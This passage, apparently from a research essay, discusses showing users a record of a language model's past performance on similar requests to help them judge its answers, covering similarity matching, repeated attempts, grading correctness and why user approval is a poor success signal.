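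The teams got better with practice. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They started with no information about the agents and learned by watching which questions each one got right, in effect remembering past cases.

### A record of similar past requests

A case-based format for a language model would show users how the model did on similar past requests. A pharmacist who asks about a drug for a child might see that the model answered 13 of 20 similar questions correctly, and could open the seven it got wrong. Parts of this format already exist. Schmaltz's method draws on nearby training cases, but its tests involved no readers. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject, but the teams in their study had to remember this themselves. Neither study tested whether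 people make better decisions when they can see a list of past requests and outcomes.

Deciding which requests are similar is difficult because the same instruction can come with different material. "Summarise this contract" could refer to a two-page lease or a merger agreement. In the puzzle study, the same kind of instruction led to errors 19% of the time when the other pieces looked different and 50% of the time when some looked alike. A similarity function that compared only the instructions would have missed this difference. It would also need to compare the attached material and what the user wants done with it.

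Rabanser and colleagues found that some models' success changed considerably when the same task was phrased differently. Because results also vary between attempts, a single success is weak evidence. Recording "correct in 4 of 5 attempts" for each past request would be more informative than a tick, but it would require running each request five times instead of once.

These experiments also need a way to tell which answers are correct. At sea, a prediction can be checked against the ship's position after fifteen minutes. Tests can often show whether computer code works. An expert has to read a legal summary, and two experts may disagree about whether an omission counts as an error. Another language model can mark much of a set of short factual answers. Automatic and human marking agreed on 97% of answers to the trivia questions used by Steyvers and colleagues. Marking is less reliable for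 longer tasks, even when people prepare the answers in advance. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test because an earlier review had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

User approval would be the easiest way to record whether the AI was right in past cases, and possibly the worst. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw the AI's ordinary message accepted wrong moves about as often as correct ones. A record built from their clicks would show a success rate of nearly 80% for a model that was right 36% of the time, and the moves recorded as successes would be no more likely to be correct than the others.

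The record would also have to store how the model itself performed, which ICM does not require, so an update to the model could make the old results misleading. If the developer has kept the requests and the marked answers, the new version can attempt all the requests again before release. This works for questions with a fixed answer, but an expert would have to mark every new attempt at open-ended writing.
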